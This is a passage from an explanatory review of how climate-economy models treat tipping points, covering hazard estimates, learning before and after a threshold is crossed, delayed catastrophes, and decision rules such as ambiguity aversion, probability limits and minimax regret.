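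| Main case: average loss 5%, over 50 years, hazard 0.35% per °C | $47 | $52 | $59 | 19% |
| Severe: average loss 10%, over 5 years, hazard 0.45% per °C | $101 | $160 | $223 | 44% |

For losses of around 5% of output, about four-fifths of the increase reflects expected loss. The risk premium becomes important only when the planner is very risk-averse and the loss is both large and fast. The study of five tipping points gives a similar result. Lowering risk aversion from 3.07 to 0.67 reduces its tax only from $116 to $104, while raising risk aversion to 10 increases the tax to $146.

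This weakens Lontzek and colleagues' comparison with insurance, at least for moderate losses. A household pays more for fire insurance than the expected cost of a fire because it is risk-averse. The planner in DSICE pays mostly because the expected loss is worth avoiding, and would pay almost as much if it were barely risk-averse. However, Cai reports that greater risk aversion always raises the tax when the danger is tipping, but can lower it when the uncertainty is about economic growth.

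### How reliable the hazards are

Most of the DSICE results rest on the 2009 survey, in which only 9 to 22 experts answered the questions about each tipping point. Different readings of the same answers lead to quite different hazards. Lontzek and colleagues assume a 64% chance that at least one of the five tipping points is crossed by 2200 if the world warms by about 3 °C. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek use a separate probability for each tipping point, and for the same warming these imply a combined chance of about 90% if the five are independent. The combined hazard in this later model is 0.57% a year per degree, more than twice the hazard in the earlier one.

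An older survey by Nordhaus found even wider disagreement. He asked 19 people how likely it was that 3 °C of warming by 2090 would permanently destroy a quarter of world output. The average answer was 4.8%, but the three natural scientists averaged 12.3% and the eight economists from outside the environmental field averaged 0.4%.

Newer evidence does not clearly support the old hazard estimate for the Atlantic circulation. Experts at the June 2026 workshop reported by MacGilchrist and colleagues disagreed about whether the circulation can tip at all under realistic warming. Under the rough formula, adjusted for how slowly each loss develops and leaving aside interactions, the Atlantic circulation accounts for more than a third of the extra tax in the study of five tipping points. If it cannot tip, the other four would add about $50 to the tax, compared with $80 for all five, and the total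 would still be more than double the $36 tax without tipping.

Greenland has the highest hazard of the five, but its direct effect on the tax is small because its loss takes 1,500 years to develop and discounting removes most of the damage's present value. Better estimates for the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation would therefore change today's tax more than better estimates for the ice sheets.

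### A running hazard in nearly every large estimate

The models of Lemoine and Traeger, of Keller, Bolker and Bradford, and of Chang each contain an unknown threshold, while every DSICE study uses a running hazard. Climate scientists usually define a tipping point as a threshold. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* traces the formal definition to Lenton and colleagues, who described a critical value beyond which a tiny push causes a large change.

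Lontzek and colleagues chose a hazard because a threshold model rules out tipping in any year when the planet cools, which they consider too restrictive. They also argue that as long as the temperature keeps rising, a hazard can represent a threshold that nobody has located.

The second argument holds for a given path of rising temperatures, but the planner chooses the path and may decide to stop warming. In the study of five tipping points, warming on the path chosen without allowing for tipping is 2.8 °C in both 2100 and 2200, but the chance that at least one tipping point has occurred rises from 46% to 91% over that century. Even on the best path, where warming is almost stable at about 1.4 °C, the chance rises from 11% to 29%. If the thresholds were fixed, the risk could increase after 2100 only if temperatures reached new records.

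DSICE produces larger increases than Lemoine and Traeger's model mainly because tipping destroys more output, and in some studies because the planner discounts less or faces a much higher hazard. The running hazard does not explain the difference. If tipping costs $130 trillion, the rough formula for a running hazard gives an extra tax of $5 per tonne of CO2 with Lontzek and colleagues' hazard. The corresponding formula for Lemoine and Traeger's threshold gives about $17, because their prior makes tipping much more likely in the next few degrees of warming.

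## What is learned before crossing and what is learned too late

The size of the near-term hedge also depends on what the planner expects to learn and when. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner notices a crossing as soon as it happens. In DSICE, the planner learns nothing about the danger until the climate tips. Neither model allows for scientists finding the threshold before the world reaches it, as governments hope they will.

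People can learn about a threshold from research, from passing safely through new temperatures, or from the catastrophe itself. Research is learning by waiting, because its results come with time. Passing safely through new temperatures is learning by doing, and a planner who relies on it learns nothing by pausing, since staying at 1.5 °C doesn't show whether 1.6 °C is safe. The catastrophe reveals where the threshold was, but too late to choose a safe level. Only research gives a planner a reason to wait for better knowledge before choosing a level.

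### What an early answer is worth

In the stopping problem used earlier, each degree of warming up to 4 °C is worth 20, and crossing the threshold does 60 worth of damage. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 °C to 4 °C, and the world starts at 1 °C. A planner who must choose a final temperature in advance, without learning whether the threshold has been crossed, gains nothing on average by going past 1 °C. A planner who would notice a crossing at once should plan to stop at 2.5 °C, for an expected gain of 15. If scientists could reveal the threshold beforehand, the planner would stop just short of it and gain 30 on average.

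Research takes time, though, and the planner can go part of the way in the meantime. Let d be the value today of one unit of benefit received when the answer arrives. The best level to move to now is

$$T=\frac{5-4d}{2-d}$$

At a discount rate of 4.5% a year, this gives:

| Scientists locate the threshold | Best level to move to now |
|---|---|
| At once | 1.0 °C |
| In 5 years | 1.5 °C |
| In 10 years | 1.8 °C |
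| In 30 years | 2.3 °C |
| Never | 2.5 °C |

Expecting research results makes this planner more careful now, because hurrying could trigger the catastrophe just before the results arrive. The sooner the results are due, the greater the benefit of holding back.

But research can also weaken the case for early action. Suppose the nearest plausible threshold is 0.6 °C away and the world warms by 0.02 °C a year, so warming would take thirty years to reach it. If research shows where the threshold is in fifteen years, the planner still has fifteen years to act. Provided emissions can fall fast enough in that time, the planner can postpone some of the costly early cuts and make them only if they prove necessary. The case for early cuts therefore depends heavily on whether the answer comes before or after the world enters the range where the threshold could be.

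### How fast scientists can learn

Some facts about the climate emerge fairly quickly from temperature records. Kelly and Tan studied how soon a planner could learn the climate sensitivity. In their model, the temperature in year t is

$$T_t=\beta\,T_{t-1}+c\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{M_t}{M_0}\right)+\nu_t$$

where M is the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, M₀ is its preindustrial level and ν is random weather. The planner knows c but not β, the strength of the climate's feedbacks. The climate sensitivity is c/(1 − β), so a β close to one means extreme warming. Each year's temperature reduces the variance of the planner's estimate of β from S to

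$$\frac{S}{1+S\,T_t^{2}/\sigma^{2}}$$

where σ, the standard deviation of the weather, is 0.11 °C. The planner starts with a standard deviation of 0.13 for β. Ten years of data at 0.73 °C of warming would cut it to about 0.045.

In Kelly and Tan's model, the planner learns enough to rule out the worst cases. If the true climate sensitivity is 2.76 °C, the planner's probability that it exceeds 4.26 °C drops from 16.5% to 1.3% in five years and to 0.02% in ten. Averaged over the possible true values, the planner needs about 9 years to reject the dangerous upper tail with 99% confidence and 15 years with 99.9% confidence. Estimating the sensitivity to within 5% takes about 80 years, but Kelly and Tan find that the remaining uncertainty hardly affects policy.

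Expecting to learn this quickly halves the planner's early hedge. Without learning, initial emissions are 38% lower than they would be if the sensitivity were certain. With learning, they are 19% lower, because the planner can adjust emissions later. Learning shrinks the hedge less when the planner cares more about the future. When Kelly and Tan lowered the planner's discount rate on well-being from 5% to 3% a year, learning cut the hedge only from 47% to 36%.

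These results probably overstate how much a planner facing tipping points could rely on learning. The model has no irreversible changes, and Kelly and Tan expect adding them would make learning less useful, since a planner might be unable to undo early emissions. They also note that uncertainty about several quantities at once would slow learning. Actual learning has been slower than in their main runs, where the planner's 95% range after ten years is 2.4 to 3.3 °C. In 2021 climate scientists still gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C.

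Learning where the Atlantic circulation would collapse looks much harder. In *The dynamics of learning about a climate threshold*, Keller and McInerney (2008) used a simple model of the circulation to test when a virtual observation system could detect that the currents were changing, and when it could confidently predict whether they would shut down. The prediction relied on how fast the circulation weakened under a given amount of warming influence, since a more sensitive circulation is more likely to collapse. But a confident prediction could take a century, considerably longer than detecting a change. An observation system good enough to detect weakening might therefore fail to warn of a collapse in time. Keller and McInerney caution that the real ocean needs a much more refined model.

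At 0.02 °C a year, the world warms by 0.3 °C in fifteen years and by 2 °C in a century. Under Lemoine and Traeger's uniform prior, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 8% over fifteen years starting in 2005 and about 56% over a century. A planner can reasonably postpone some decisions until scientists have ruled out an extreme climate sensitivity. But waiting a century for a forecast of the circulation, while emissions continue, would mean taking much of the risk that the forecast was meant to help avoid.

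### Staying at the edge of the explored range

Even if no research is expected, a planner may still learn about the threshold by seeing whether warming crosses it. Only new record temperatures risk crossing it, so the expected harm from one more tonne of CO2 jumps when the temperature is at its record. The best policy may then be to hold the temperature at that level for decades.

Suppose that a tonne of emissions does $20 of harm when the temperature is below its record and $33 when it is above, and that the cost of avoiding the last tonne falls by 2% a year as technology improves. While that cost is more than $33, the planner lets the temperature rise. Once it falls below $33, further warming is no longer worthwhile, but cooling isn't worthwhile until the cost reaches $20, about 25 years later. The planner keeps the temperature constant in between.

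Lemoine and Traeger compared two versions of their model to see whether this happens in a full climate-economy simulation. In the version without inertia, where the temperature responds to CO2 immediately, the planner holds warming constant for most of a century. In the version with inertia, the plateau disappears. (They adjusted the climate equations so that the version without inertia would produce similar policy before adding the tipping point, and they warn against comparing the exact numbers.)

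Inertia removes the plateau partly by shrinking the jump in harm. If only a tenth of the extra $13 depended on this year's temperature, the harm would jump from $31.70 to $33, and the falling cost of abatement would cover that gap in two years. Inertia also gives the planner less control over the temperature. In the full model, the temperature stops rising only when CO2 is already falling, and holding it there would require raising emissions again, which is usually not worthwhile.

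Inertia also makes it less reassuring to have reached a temperature safely, because past emissions may already have committed the world to a higher one. A planner who wants to stop at a particular temperature has to cut emissions before reaching it, without knowing whether the remaining warming is safe.

Researchers dispute how much of this applies to the real climate. *Steering the Climate System* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) argued that the cheapest way to stay below a chosen temperature uses inertia to postpone emissions cuts. *Steering the Climate System: Comment* (Mattauch, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) replied that there is no substantial lag between CO2 emissions and warming, so the argument for delay is invalid. If the comment is right, keeping the temperature constant mainly means keeping net CO2 emissions near zero. A planner could do that for decades, so the plateau may be more realistic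 than Lemoine and Traeger's full model suggests.

### Crossing without noticing

Even if warming follows emissions quickly, the damage from crossing a threshold may take much longer to appear. In AZoCleantech's *MOC Projections are Deeply Uncertain*, Klaus Keller says that a low risk of the Atlantic circulation collapsing this century does not mean we are safe. He compares this to jumping off a cliff, where the first few seconds are painless.

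In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) analyse what a planner should do when past actions may already have triggered a catastrophe. As in their earlier model, the catastrophe strikes at a random time after the threshold is crossed unnoticed. They call the probability that past actions have already triggered it the "legacy of the past".

The legacy depends on how quickly the world reached its present state. Liski and Salanié (2020), in a draft of the same paper, write the probability of getting to year t without a catastrophe as

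$$p_t=1-F(\bar Q_t)+\int_{S<\bar Q_t}e^{-\alpha\,(t-T(S))}\,dF(S)$$

Here Q̄ is the highest level reached so far, F is the prior for the threshold S, and T(S) is the date on which the world passed S. A triggered catastrophe strikes at rate α, so the average delay is 1/α years. The integral covers worlds that have crossed the threshold but haven't yet suffered the consequences. The legacy is their share of all the worlds still free of catastrophe:

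$$\pi_t=1-\frac{1-F(\bar Q_t)}{p_t}$$

The table applies this to a world that warmed steadily from 0.73 °C to 2 °C, using Lemoine and Traeger's uniform prior.

| Time taken to reach 2 °C | Legacy, average delay 10 years | Legacy, average delay 50 years | Legacy, average delay 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 15% | 30% | 34% |
| 64 years | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| 150 years | 4% | 15% | 28% |

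If the delay averages ten years, a slow approach reduces the chance of having crossed from an initial 36% to a few per cent, but if it averages two centuries, even 150 years of calm rule out very little.

Both standard models are limiting cases of this one. When the delay shrinks to zero, the legacy is always zero, as in an unknown-threshold model. If the world has already passed the highest possible threshold, the legacy is one and only the date of the catastrophe is unknown, as in a hazard-rate model. The match with hazard-rate models is looser, because in most of them the planner can change the yearly risk, whereas α is constant here.

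### Fatalism and caution

A delay has two effects on policy. It postpones the loss, so discounting makes crossing the threshold look less costly. It also creates the legacy, which can make the planner either more or less careful. In their draft, Liski and Salanié combine the two in a condition for when to stop increasing the stock Q:

$$\nu(Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\delta}\Big[\pi\,D'(Q)+(1-\pi)\,\rho(Q)\,D(Q)\Big]$$

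The left side, ν, is the benefit of a slightly higher stock, and D is the loss if the catastrophe strikes at that stock level. The term with D′ covers the case where the catastrophe is already coming and a higher stock can only make it worse. The term with D covers the case where it isn't coming yet but a further increase might trigger it, with probability ρ per unit of increase. The fraction in front discounts the loss for the delay, at the rate δ.

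This condition applies when a planner who knew the catastrophe was coming would want a higher stock than one who knew the world was still safe. The earlier example, in which the next 0.1 °C of warming is worth 2.6 − T trillion dollars and the catastrophe costs $13.6 trillion, shows when this happens. Without a delay, warming should stop at 2 °C. With an average delay of fifty years and a discount rate of 4.5%, discounting reduces the loss to 31% of its size. The table shows the best levels for a loss of fixed size and for one that grows with the square of the temperature at the time of the catastrophe.

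| Loss from catastrophe | Best level if no catastrophe is pending | Best level if one is certain to come |
|---|---|---|
| $13.6 trillion at any temperature | 2.4 °C | 2.6 °C |
| $13.6 trillion at 2 °C, rising with the square of temperature | 2.3 °C | 2.15 °C |

If a catastrophe would cause the same loss at any temperature, restraint is pointless once the catastrophe is on its way. A planner who thinks there is a 60% chance that it is on its way therefore lets warming reach 2.5 °C. If the loss would be greater in a hotter world, a planner at 2.3 °C who is nearly sure that a catastrophe is coming should cool the planet to limit the damage. If nothing happens for long enough, the planner becomes less sure that one is coming and lets the temperature return to 2.3 °C.

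In this cautious case, a greater legacy leads to stricter early cuts but doesn't change the long-run temperature. Liski and Salanié give the example of an epidemic that may already be about to overwhelm hospitals. The best response can be a strict lockdown, followed by a return to the infection level at which the lockdown began. Their 2019 draft associated rapid past growth with more caution and less total exploration, but the 2026 version shows that the effect can go either way.

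Climate change usually belongs on the cautious side. Liski and Salanié's 2020 draft includes a simple climate model in which the catastrophe multiplies the harm from each tonne of CO2 in the air by k. The best long-run amount of extra CO2 for a planner who knows the catastrophe is coming, as a share of the best amount without one, is

$$\frac{\gamma+\delta+\alpha}{\gamma+\delta+k\alpha}$$

where γ is the rate at which nature removes CO2. With removal of 0.5% a year, a discount rate of 4.5% and a tripling of harm, the share is 43% for an average delay of ten years, 64% for fifty years and 85% for two hundred. Preparing for a catastrophe that has already begun can therefore justify large cuts, but much smaller ones if it will take centuries to arrive.

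### When survival is a reason for caution

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, consider a world where nobody can reduce the damage from a catastrophe. Actions such as burning fossil fuel bring a benefit now but add to a stock that never shrinks. Once the stock crosses an unknown tipping point, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from zero to a fixed rate, but the planner doesn't notice the crossing. If the catastrophe occurs, it ends all further benefits.

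As long as the tipping point may lie ahead, the planner should hold back, because each action permanently brings it closer. Guillouet and Martimort call this the irreversibility effect. The effect would exist even if the planner knew exactly where the tipping point was.

Another year without a catastrophe also has what is called a pseudo-learning effect. It suggests that the tipping point still lies ahead, which makes the planner more careful because there is more left to protect. Near the highest possible tipping point, an end-of-support effect works in the opposite direction. The planner is almost sure that the world has already crossed the actual tipping point and sees little reason to keep holding back.

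One of their examples shows how strong the good news can be. The planner believes there is a 90% chance that the tipping point is already behind and a 10% chance that it lies at a stock of 10. Ignoring the danger would mean an action of 2 in every period. The planner starts at 1.85, close to that level, while one who knew the tipping point was at 10 would start at 0.59. If it has been crossed, a catastrophe should come quickly, after one period on average. After five periods without one, the probability that the world has already crossed falls from 90% to about 6%. By then the planner is acting more cautiously than one who had known the tipping point's position all along, and has much less room left before reaching it. (The end-of-support effect changes the last action before the tipping point by only about a millionth.)

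This result contradicts the intuition that a good safety record justifies taking more risk. But the planner's early recklessness depends on being unable to reduce the harm, much as in Liski and Salanié's fatalistic case, and on the catastrophe arriving soon after the crossing. If the delay were decades, the planner would learn very little from five quiet years.

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily make such a planner more careful either. Guillouet and Martimort conjecture that if scientists could provide outside evidence, more precise confirmation that the threshold had been crossed would lead to higher emissions, because there would be nothing left to save. If lower emissions could still reduce the damage, the same evidence could justify deeper cuts.

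### Acting on false alarms

Evidence about whether a threshold has been crossed may also be wrong. In *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, Tankov and De Angelis model a world where the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that can be emitted before reaching a tipping point, is uncertain and measurements of whether the world has tipped are noisy. People in the model are reluctant to cut emissions before the world tips but want to avoid the physical risks that follow. The best policy depends on how much of the budget is left and how likely a crossing seems, and it alternates between strong and weak action.

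An invented example shows how noise can produce this pattern. Suppose that a yearly test raises an alarm 70% of the time if the world has tipped and 30% of the time if it hasn't. The planner starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the world has tipped, and switches to strong policy if that probability rises above 50%. One alarm raises it to 37% and a second raises it to 58%, so the planner acts. If the next year's test raises no alarm, the probability falls back to 37% and the planner relaxes the policy.

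This alternation differs from the lockdown followed by reopening in Liski and Salanié's model, where a long quiet period steadily reduces the fear of a pending catastrophe. With noisy measurements, that fear can rise again at any time. The alternation also depends on people's reluctance to act before tipping, so it is weak support for waiting for a warning before acting. Waiting would be an especially poor strategy for the Atlantic circulation, because the experts at the 2026 workshop judged the statistical warning signals unfit for real-world use.

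### Which combinations strengthen early action

Early action should be strongest when the world could cross a threshold soon, the damage would follow quickly, and research could locate the threshold within a decade or so. Holding back then means giving up only a few years of benefits, and the world can still stop short of the threshold once research has found it. The prospect of fast research justifies weaker early action when the nearest plausible threshold is far away and governments could cut emissions quickly later.

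If research would take a century, waiting for it is no longer useful. Governments have to choose a level using what they know now, and their hedge should be close to the best one in models without such research. This hedge may be weaker than the prospect of a quick answer would justify, as in the stopping problem, but governments can't safely postpone it.

A long delay between crossing a threshold and the resulting damage lowers the present value of that damage. At a discount rate of 4.5%, a loss of fixed size counts for 69% of its value if the average delay is ten years, 31% if it is fifty and 10% if it is two hundred. At 1.5%, the figures are 87%, 57% and 25%. A delay can still justify stronger early cuts if the world may recently have crossed a threshold and a cooler climate would reduce the damage. Part of the reason to act immediately is then to prepare for a loss that may already be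 on its way. The case for immediate action weakens with each decade without damage only if the damage should have appeared by then.

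## Choosing a hedge when the probabilities are not trusted

Every hedge discussed so far depends on probabilities that are partly guesswork, whether the modellers chose them, as Lemoine and Traeger did, or took them from a survey of experts, as in DSICE. Expected utility, the standard rule of maximising average well-being, treats these guesses like the odds of a fair coin. A planner who distrusts them can use a different rule. The alternatives usually call for more early action, but some add a few per cent to the carbon tax while others require an almost complete end to emissions within decades.

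### Disliking unknown odds

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. If drawing red wins a prize, expected utility theory gives a planner no reason to prefer either urn, unless the planner suspects that one colour is more common in the second. Many people prefer the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins. This extra dislike of poorly known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

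Lemoine and Traeger add it to DICE by changing how the planner combines the value of an untipped world, V₀, with that of a tipped one, V₁. The ordinary average gives way to

$$V_{\text{eff}}=f^{-1}\left[(1-h)\,f(V_0)+h\,f(V_1)\right]$$

where h is the chance of tipping and f is a curve that flattens as its input rises. If f is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. The more f bends, the more weight the planner gives to the worse outcome. The planner treats only the threshold this way, because the temperature record makes the odds of a hot or cold year fairly well known.

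Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the tax. In an invented example, the world is worth 100 if it doesn't tip and 50 if it does. An ambiguity-neutral planner would give up 0.5 to reduce the chance of tipping by one percentage point, whatever the initial chance. If f is the logarithm, the planner would give up 0.69 when the chance is 1%, but only 0.37 when it is 90%. When tipping is nearly certain, a planner who gives extra weight to poor outcomes would rather save resources for the tipped world than spend them on slightly reducing the chance of tipping.

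In the climate runs, the chance of tipping in any one year is small, so ambiguity aversion strengthens the marginal hazard effect and raises the tax modestly. Lemoine and Traeger vary the planner's aversion to threshold uncertainty from 2, which is neutral, to 100, which they call extreme. For a tipping point of medium strength, the extreme setting raises the 2015 tax by 6%, or less than a dollar per tonne of CO2. By 2050 the increase is 12% for stronger feedbacks and 7% for weaker carbon sinks. The increase is small because ambiguity aversion magnifies the loss from tipping, and that loss is small in this version of DICE. Lemoine and Traeger also find only a small increase in the tax in their 2016 article.

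*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, by Barnett, Brock and colleagues, reports a much larger response. Its planner can pay for research into a clean technology that would end emissions, and worries that the model's probabilities are wrong. When this worry is strong, the social cost of warming more than triples and research spending rises from 0.6% to 3.3% of output, but initial emissions fall by only 9%. Most of the response comes from doubts about when the technology will arrive, and doubts about the climate's sensitivity to emissions have almost no effect. The hedge in this model is therefore mainly research, and its size would be easy to misjudge from the social cost of warming alone.

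### Whether emissions cuts reduce disagreement

Ambiguity aversion favours emissions cuts most clearly when the cuts bring experts' estimates closer together. Suppose two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 50% under weak policy, and at 5% and 10% under strong policy. Strong policy reduces both the average chance and the disagreement, so a planner who dislikes ambiguity has an extra reason to choose it. Suppose instead that both experts say 50% under weak policy, but one says 5% and the other 45% under strong policy. The planner gives extra weight to the pessimist, who thinks the cuts barely work, and so has less reason to make them.

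In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni turn this into a general condition, which also depends on how the planner's ambiguity aversion changes with well-being. They test it on an earlier survey of 12 climate scientists about a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. One scientist didn't answer, and three saw no chance of a collapse. The other eight gave fairly low odds for slight warming, but their estimates differed more for greater warming. At 4 °C of warming between 2000 and 2100, three of them put the chance at 40% or more, and at 6 °C two put it at 90%.

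Because disagreement grows with warming, cutting emissions reduces it. When Berger and colleagues add the survey to a version of DICE, ambiguity aversion raises abatement significantly. This differs from Lemoine and Traeger's result partly because the inputs differ. Berger and colleagues assume that a collapse would reduce output by 20%, a figure they describe as rather speculative.

### A limit on the odds of catastrophe

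A planner can also set an acceptable chance of catastrophe and look for the best policy that stays within it. McInerney and Keller (2006), in *What are reliable climate change strategies in the face of uncertain climate*, compare this approach with ordinary expected utility in DICE. They treat four quantities as uncertain, including the climate sensitivity and the damage from a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which could range from zero to 3% of world output.

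| Policy | Abatement rate | Chance of collapse within 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| No emissions cuts | 0% | More than 1 in 3 |
| Highest expected utility | Just over 10% in 2005, almost 30% after 150 years | Almost unchanged |
| Limit of 1 in 10 | Over 80% within 60 years | 1 in 10 |
| Limit of 1 in 100 | Almost 90% within 40 years | 1 in 100 |

The policy with the highest expected utility spends money on abatement for 150 years but barely protects the circulation. It lowers average warming in 2105 only from 3.6 °C to 3.3 °C, whereas the 1-in-10 limit lowers it to 2.2 °C. The policy's cuts pay for themselves by reducing ordinary climate damage, but in the model, cutting enough to save the circulation would cost more than the circulation is worth. McInerney and Keller suspect that a lower discount rate and a better account of how abatement technology develops would make the optimal policy more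 protective.

They defend limits on the odds by pointing to dikes, reservoirs and nuclear power stations, whose designers often work to an accepted chance of failure. But someone has to justify the number. Nothing in the model favours 1 in 10 over 1 in 100. Any limit that changes the policy also has an implied price, because the planner behaves like one who maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[W]-\lambda\,P(\text{collapse})$$

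where W is well-being and λ is an additional penalty for a collapse, large enough to keep the chance P at the limit. A government might accept such a penalty because a collapse would do harm that the model leaves out. It could then state the penalty openly and debate its size.

Limiting the odds of crossing a threshold also requires trustworthy odds. Starting from 0.73 °C, a limit of 1 in 10 lets warming reach 1.1 °C under Lemoine and Traeger's main prior. Warming can reach only 1.0 °C if the prior's upper bound is 3 °C, but 1.6 °C if the bound is 9 °C. Nobody has measured this bound, and raising it from 3 °C to 9 °C increases the allowance for further warming almost fourfold.

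The limit also has to cover a fixed period. A government that accepts a new 10% risk each time it survives the last one will have run a total risk of about 65% after ten rounds. The same questions apply to risk ceilings for AI.

### Giving up a little on average

Robust decision-making looks for a policy that performs acceptably across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best on average. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses*, define robustness as accepting a slightly lower average in return for much better results in the worst cases. Their planner maximises

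$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[W]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{worst }1\%}]$$

β is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. At β = 1 the rule is ordinary expected utility, and at β = 0 it counts only the worst 1% of cases. The model is a 2007 version of DICE with 2,662 equally likely combinations of assumptions. In half of these combinations, the Atlantic circulation cannot collapse.

A planner who fully trusts the probabilities cuts emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100, while one who doesn't trust them at all cuts by just over 20% and about 80%. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome without climate policy to 100 for the best, reducing confidence lowers average well-being by about three points at most and raises the average of the worst 1% by well over ten. As confidence nears zero, however, the planner gives up a lot for small further gains. The robust policy also does worse than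 the ordinary one if the climate turns out to be mild.

Very little of this extra caution is a hedge against the threshold. The worst cases in the model come mainly from a very high climate sensitivity, so a planner with no confidence in the probabilities would make deep emissions cuts even after learning that the circulation can't collapse. The threshold matters more to a planner with intermediate confidence, who would tighten or relax policy if scientists could establish in 2075 whether the circulation is vulnerable. McInerney and colleagues value that information at about 20% of world output in 2005, or roughly $12 trillion.

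The weakness of any worst-case rule is that someone has to decide which cases to include. Maximising well-being in the single worst case would not work here, because the distributions have long tails and each larger sample would contain a worse case. McInerney and colleagues therefore average well-being over the worst 1% of cases. This makes the answer more stable, but even at β = 0 the planner needs the distrusted probabilities to identify those cases. The 1% cutoff is also a convention they borrow from finance.

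### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between how well a policy does and how well the best policy for the same circumstances would have done. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_x\,\max_s\left[W(x^{*}_s,s)-W(x,s)\right]$$

where x is a policy, s a possible state of the world, and x*ₛ the best policy for that state. Probabilities don't appear in the formula. An invented example shows how it works.

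| Policy | Loss in a mild climate | Loss in a severe climate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Fast cuts | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Fast cuts maximise expected utility only if the chance of a severe climate is above 20%, but they are the better choice under minimax regret whatever that chance is. Adding a third possibility, in which the climate is mild and clean technology proves so expensive that fast cuts lose 9, raises the largest regret from fast cuts to 9. Slow cuts then become the better choice under minimax regret, even if the new case is extremely unlikely.

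*Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty* (Rezai and van der Ploeg, 2017) reports a similar result. It compares the climate components of three integrated assessment models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, and a model in which burning fossil fuels causes no warming. Adding or removing the no-warming model switches the minimax regret policy between the best policy for PAGE and the best policy for FUND. The max-min rule, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, is stricter. It selects the best policy for DICE, whose climate responds most strongly of the models compared.

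The most extensive recent application is by Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They build 100 models by combining published assumptions about the economy, the climate, the cost of abatement and the damage from warming. They find the best emissions path for each model and then test every path in all 100. The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net CO2 emissions by 2050. Its expected peak warming averages 2.2 °C across the models and does not exceed 2.6 °C in any of them. Across all combinations of paths and models, expected peak warming averages 2.6 °C and reaches 5 °C.

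Fast cuts are the better hedge because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret is about fifteen times as great. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so this result too depends heavily on which damage estimates the researchers include.

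A planner who gives every model equal weight and maximises expected well-being ends emissions nearly thirty years later. Regret aversion probably does not explain the whole gap. Among the study's 100 paths, the one with the lowest average regret also ends emissions in 2050. With equal weights, that path must also have the highest average well-being of the 100, because average regret equals a fixed number minus average well-being. An expected-utility planner limited to the same 100 paths would therefore choose it too. The slower path was not one of the 100, so at least part of the gap may arise because that path was optimised from scratch, while the 2050 path was picked from a ready-made list.

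Rennels and colleagues also leave out learning. They fix each path at the start, so a planner who cuts emissions too slowly never corrects the mistake. This probably exaggerates the regret from a slow start. In Kelly and Tan's model, learning halved the early hedge. An irreversible threshold would weaken this objection, since a correction could come too late, but Rennels and colleagues don't include climate tipping points among their deep uncertainties. Their case for faster cuts rests mainly on disagreement about damages and future economic growth.

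### The case for keeping expected utility

Defenders of expected utility can reply that a cautious rule often amounts to a pessimistic prior that nobody has defended. Barnett and colleagues calculate the single set of probabilities under which a planner maximizing expected utility would choose their robust policy. The original probabilities give a 60% chance that the clean technology arrives before the planner learns how severe damages will be. At the highest level of distrust in those probabilities that they report in detail, the planner acts as if that chance were 22%. On this view, a supporter of the robust policy has to either argue for the 22% figure directly or explain why policy should follow a figure they don't believe.

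Expected utility is also consistent, in that it follows from a few simple axioms, at least one of which each alternative violates. Minimax regret, for instance, can reverse its ranking of two policies when a third is added that nobody would choose. In the table above, suppose a reckless policy would gain 7 in a mild climate and lose 30 in a severe one. The largest regret from fast cuts rises to 9, because in a mild climate their outcome is 9 below that of the reckless policy. The largest regret from slow cuts is still 8, so slow cuts become the minimax regret choice.

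Berger and colleagues agree with decision theorists who think it isn't irrational to violate the axioms of expected utility when information is this poor. Expected utility requires a single probability, and averaging two experts' estimates of 0% and 90% gives a number neither believes. Defenders of expected utility are right that a pessimistic prior should be stated openly, but their argument doesn't determine which prior to use. Calculating the probabilities implied by a cautious rule, as Barnett and colleagues do, at least lets people judge whether the rule's pessimism is plausible.

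### When the rule matters more than the loss

*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) found that attitudes to uncertainty matter as much as the discount factor in ranking climate policies. Whether they matter more than the size of the catastrophe depends on how large the catastrophe is. The earlier example, in which the next 0.1 °C of warming is worth 2.6 − T trillion dollars, shows why. The table gives the temperature at which warming that starts from 0.73 °C should stop.

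| Rule | Loss of $1.4 trillion | Loss of $13.6 trillion | Loss of $27 trillion | Loss of $136 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, threshold at most 4.27 °C | 2.5 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.6 °C | 0.7 °C |
| Max-min, upper bound between 3 °C and 9 °C | 2.4 °C | 1.6 °C | 1.1 °C | 0.7 °C |
| Expected value with a 1-in-10 limit on crossing | 1.1 °C | 1.1 °C | 1.1 °C | 0.7 °C |

The max-min planner considers every upper bound from 3 °C to 9 °C and prepares for the worst, which is 3 °C. Rezai and van der Ploeg describe this rule as infinite ambiguity aversion. For a loss of $13.6 trillion, the rule lowers the stopping point as much as doubling the loss would. When the loss is very large, all three planners stop immediately, so the choice of rule makes no difference. When the loss is small, max-min changes little, but the limit on the odds still requires drastic action.

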